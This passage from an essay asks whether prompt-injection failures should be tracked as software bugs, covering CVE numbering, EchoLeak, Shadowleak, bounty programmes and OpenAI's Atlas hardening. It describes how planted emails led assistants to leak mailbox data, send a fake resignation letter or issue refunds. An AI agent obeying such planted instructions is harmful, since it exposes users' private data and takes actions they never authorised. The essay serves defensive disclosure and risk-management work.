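It is less clear whether the CVE number should go to the model or to each application. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the CVE Program requires one shared number if that functionality cannot be used securely, and a separate number for each vulnerable product if it can. For prompt injection, this depends on whether developers can build a secure application around a model that sometimes follows planted instructions. Designs such as CaMeL suggest that they can for many tasks. If so, each application that gives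 its model too much power has its own vulnerability.

Practice seems to be moving in the same direction, though slowly. In January, the CVE Program (2025) recorded that a survey of its AI working group about which cases should receive a CVE number had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October, the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2025), the group found that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

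Organisations that assign identifiers to software vulnerabilities have accepted some prompt injections. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerability records under the weakness type used for prompt injection. The latest, from November 2026, concerns a chat assistant in the product OpsTree REMS that reveals its hidden system prompt to logged-in users.

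Much of the programme's other recent work on AI concerns vulnerabilities that AI systems find in ordinary software, and it doesn't settle how to handle failures of language models themselves. In July, the programme held a forum on these vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people registered (CVE Program, 2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies assign CVE numbers to the vulnerabilities their systems find.

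### EchoLeak

One prompt injection vulnerability was reported and fixed through the ordinary process for software bugs. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an organisation's mail and documents. The security company Aim Security discovered that an outsider's email could make it leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the attack, calls this the first real-world exploit of its kind against a production LLM system.

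Microsoft assigns CVE numbers for its own products and registered EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. It fixed the hosted service and reported no known exploitation of customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft both owned the application and ran the service, so nobody had to work out who should fix the flaw.

EchoLeak's severity was less straightforward to score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly confidentiality is affected. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it over a network without privileges or any action by the user.

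CVSS scores are also a poor fit for failures that happen only some of the time. The base score has no metric for how often an attack works, and the closest one, attack complexity, is rated only low or high. An email attack that succeeds in one run out of twenty could therefore get the same score as one that nearly always succeeds.

The same injection can also do much more harm in one application than in another. David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, then considering the worst outcome. In the shop, the worst outcome could be a £10,000 refund before the developer adds the limit and £100 afterwards, even if the model obeys hidden instructions just as often.

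EchoLeak required four conditions at once: an outsider could put text in front of the assistant, the assistant could read internal files, the model followed the planted text, and data could leave. Ordinary software controls all but the third, so a developer could block the attack without making the model any less likely to follow planted text. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a repair of this kind, in which Amazon addressed a data leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

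That paper also describes an earlier leak in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It too began with an email and took sensitive data from the user's inbox, but it required the user to click a link. The July fix may have fully stopped that attack, but it did not prevent EchoLeak, which combined similar parts and needed no click.

### What the bounty programmes accept

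Companies also decide what counts as a vulnerability when they pay outsiders to find one. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The table compares the programmes of three large developers with CVE and with the reporting system the researchers built.

| Programme | What it accepts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Vulnerabilities with a security impact, in AI products or any others | Excludes most evasions of imperfect filters and products never offered to the public |
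| Google's AI bounty | Three of Google's four categories of prompt attack | Sends content violations to other channels |
| OpenAI | Vulnerabilities through its bounty; safety incidents through a separate form | Covers only its own systems |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities through the HackerOne platform | Covers only its own systems |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw, with or without an attacker or actual harm | Refers cases of child sexual abuse material elsewhere |

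Someone reporting a failure may find it hard to tell which team should handle it or whether it qualifies for a reward. A jailbreak that produces forbidden content and an injection that leaks private data may use the same technique, but a company may send them to different teams. OpenAI says it rewards new prompt-injection paths and possible data exposures, but it is unclear whether "new" covers a reworded version of a known attack.

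OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered bounties for bypassing their models' safeguards. In September 2025, Kate S of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute welcomed these programmes in the Institute's post *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that developers define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and give each report a unique identifier so that others can track and reproduce it.

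They cautioned that a programme does not by itself make a model safer, and that sorting the reports can take a lot of work. They left open how to judge a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. Rowe adds in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer needs mature security management first, or it might mishandle the reports it receives.

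Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition resembles the second part of the CVE definition but covers much more than security. If the assistant misread an order total and refunded an honest customer too much, that would be a flaw even though nobody attacked it. They acknowledge that deciding what to report involves value judgements about how an AI system should behave, and that others may disagree with their categories.

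### Reducing risk without closing the hole

The NCSC's support for bug-style reporting is consistent with David C's warning that prompt injection isn't like SQL injection, because the joint post is about how developers learn of failures and his argument is about what they can do next. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The shop's assistant is one when a customer gets it to refund an order that she has no right to change.

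Developers can usually fix a classical confused deputy by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C argues that they can't fully do this inside a language model, so they should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix. Above all, he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says that a task may be unsuitable for a language model if its owner can't accept the remaining risk. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reports a similar view from experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug". Models are useful partly because they follow instructions wherever they find them.

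OpenAI accepts much of this but still talks about finding and patching. Atlas is its web browser, with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the cycle behind a security update to that agent:

1. An attacker model, trained much like GPT-Red, tries its drafts on a simulated copy of the agent. It also sees the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't.
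2. When it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, with priority for attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.
3. Engineers use the records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's input and other protections around it.
4. OpenAI sends the retrained agent to all Atlas users.

OpenAI can also apply the same cycle to techniques it sees real attackers using. In one test, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

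Much of this resembles ordinary bug handling. OpenAI owns the product, looks for failures before outsiders exploit them and can update every user at once. But the post gives no attack success rate before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much it helped. It also gives no public identifier that customers could use to look up the new class of attacks. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely to be fully "solved". The later results for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this, since training made the model much more resistant but some attacks still worked.

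OpenAI also leaves part of the defence to users, advising them not to give the agent broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because these make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. The shop's staff make almost exactly this request each morning when they ask the assistant to work through the inbox. Retraining the model would reduce the danger, but so would narrowing the request, which the shop can do itself.

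### The case for treating failures as bugs

The bug system gives people somewhere to send a report and makes someone responsible for answering it. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw, and that many jailbreaks ended up on social media. The reporting forms they compared had between 7 and 53 fields. Most collected only the model's name or left other details to an open text box, although developers also need to know the model's version and how and where the user accessed it.

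Suppose the shop's developer finds that her poisoned email also fools models from three other companies. She would have to find and fill in each company's form, because the researchers saw little evidence that model developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI lets her write one report and send it to several model developers, databases and coordinators. Only six fields are required. It has not yet been tested whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

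Shared records matter because customers often can't detect these failures themselves. In 2025, researchers reported Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so monitoring on a victim's computer or company network might have recorded nothing. A customer in that position would depend on OpenAI to disclose the flaw.

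A separate database for AI flaws might not fill the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open collection based on the same idea as CVE. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and notes that it doesn't currently cover systems in operation. Security teams already consult CVE records, so they are more likely to see a flaw listed there.

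Supporters also hope the system will bring deadlines. OpenAI received the Shadowleak report in June and fixed the flaw in early August, while Microsoft needed about five months for the Copilot leak of 2024. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites a case study in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report about language software. But a CVE number alone wouldn't speed up repairs. The CVE rules require an authority to publish a record within 72 hours of publicly disclosing a number it has assigned, but they set no deadline for fixing the flaw. Repair deadlines have to come from disclosure policies, which often give a company a fixed period to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it.

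### The case against

The main danger is false closure, in which people treat a problem as solved because its report is closed. If the shop's managers see "prompt injection: fixed" in a list of bugs, they might decide the refund limit is no longer necessary and remove it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that patches for machine-learning flaws often close a security hole only partly, while costing a lot of money or significantly reducing performance. A status that can only be "open" or "fixed" can't record these drawbacks.

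The number of possible attacks makes the problem worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which three defences removed 18.8%, 12.5% and 7.3% of the distinct vulnerabilities that a scanner had found. None reduced the number of attack methods that worked. PIGuard, the filter that removed 12.5%, lowered the attack success rate the most, so a team that looked only at that rate would have overestimated its progress.

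Filing a bug report for every successful attack prompt could also overwhelm the people who review the reports. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum described this happening with conventional software flaws. AI tools were producing more reports, including duplicates and false alarms, and volunteers who maintain open-source software were struggling to check them. A scanner that attacks a language model can produce hundreds of successful prompts overnight, and many may exploit the same weakness.

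Defenders of the bug model can reasonably reply that the CVE rules already prevent a separate number for every wording. The rules also let an authority treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep it under an existing number. Ordinary software flaws recur in new places too. Programmers have fixed many individual cases of SQL injection without assuming that any one fix eliminated the whole class.

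The comparison with SQL injection also helps the critics. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare through better defaults only after a decade of break-ins. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to their products without planning for prompt injection. Reports of prompt injection may lead to safer designs, but they can't spread the use of a fix like parameterised queries, because language models have no equivalent.

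The two sides disagree more about what "fixed" means than about reporting. Reports, owners and shared records help with all three of the shop's failures, but the developer can fully fix only the staff page and the refund limit. She can also treat a particular route to harm as a bug. For example, if an email can trigger a refund on someone else's order, that bug has a clear specification, a cause in the permissions and a patch in the payment software.

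The model's tendency to obey planted text needs an entry that stays open. The entry might record that 2 of 400 test attacks succeeded with the current model and filter, and that the worst known outcome is a false refund of up to £100 per order. It might also state that the developer is responsible and must repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. A run of blocked refunds on strangers' orders could warn the shop before one of the toaster emails succeeds. If the managers can't accept the remaining losses, they should stop the assistant from issuing refunds.
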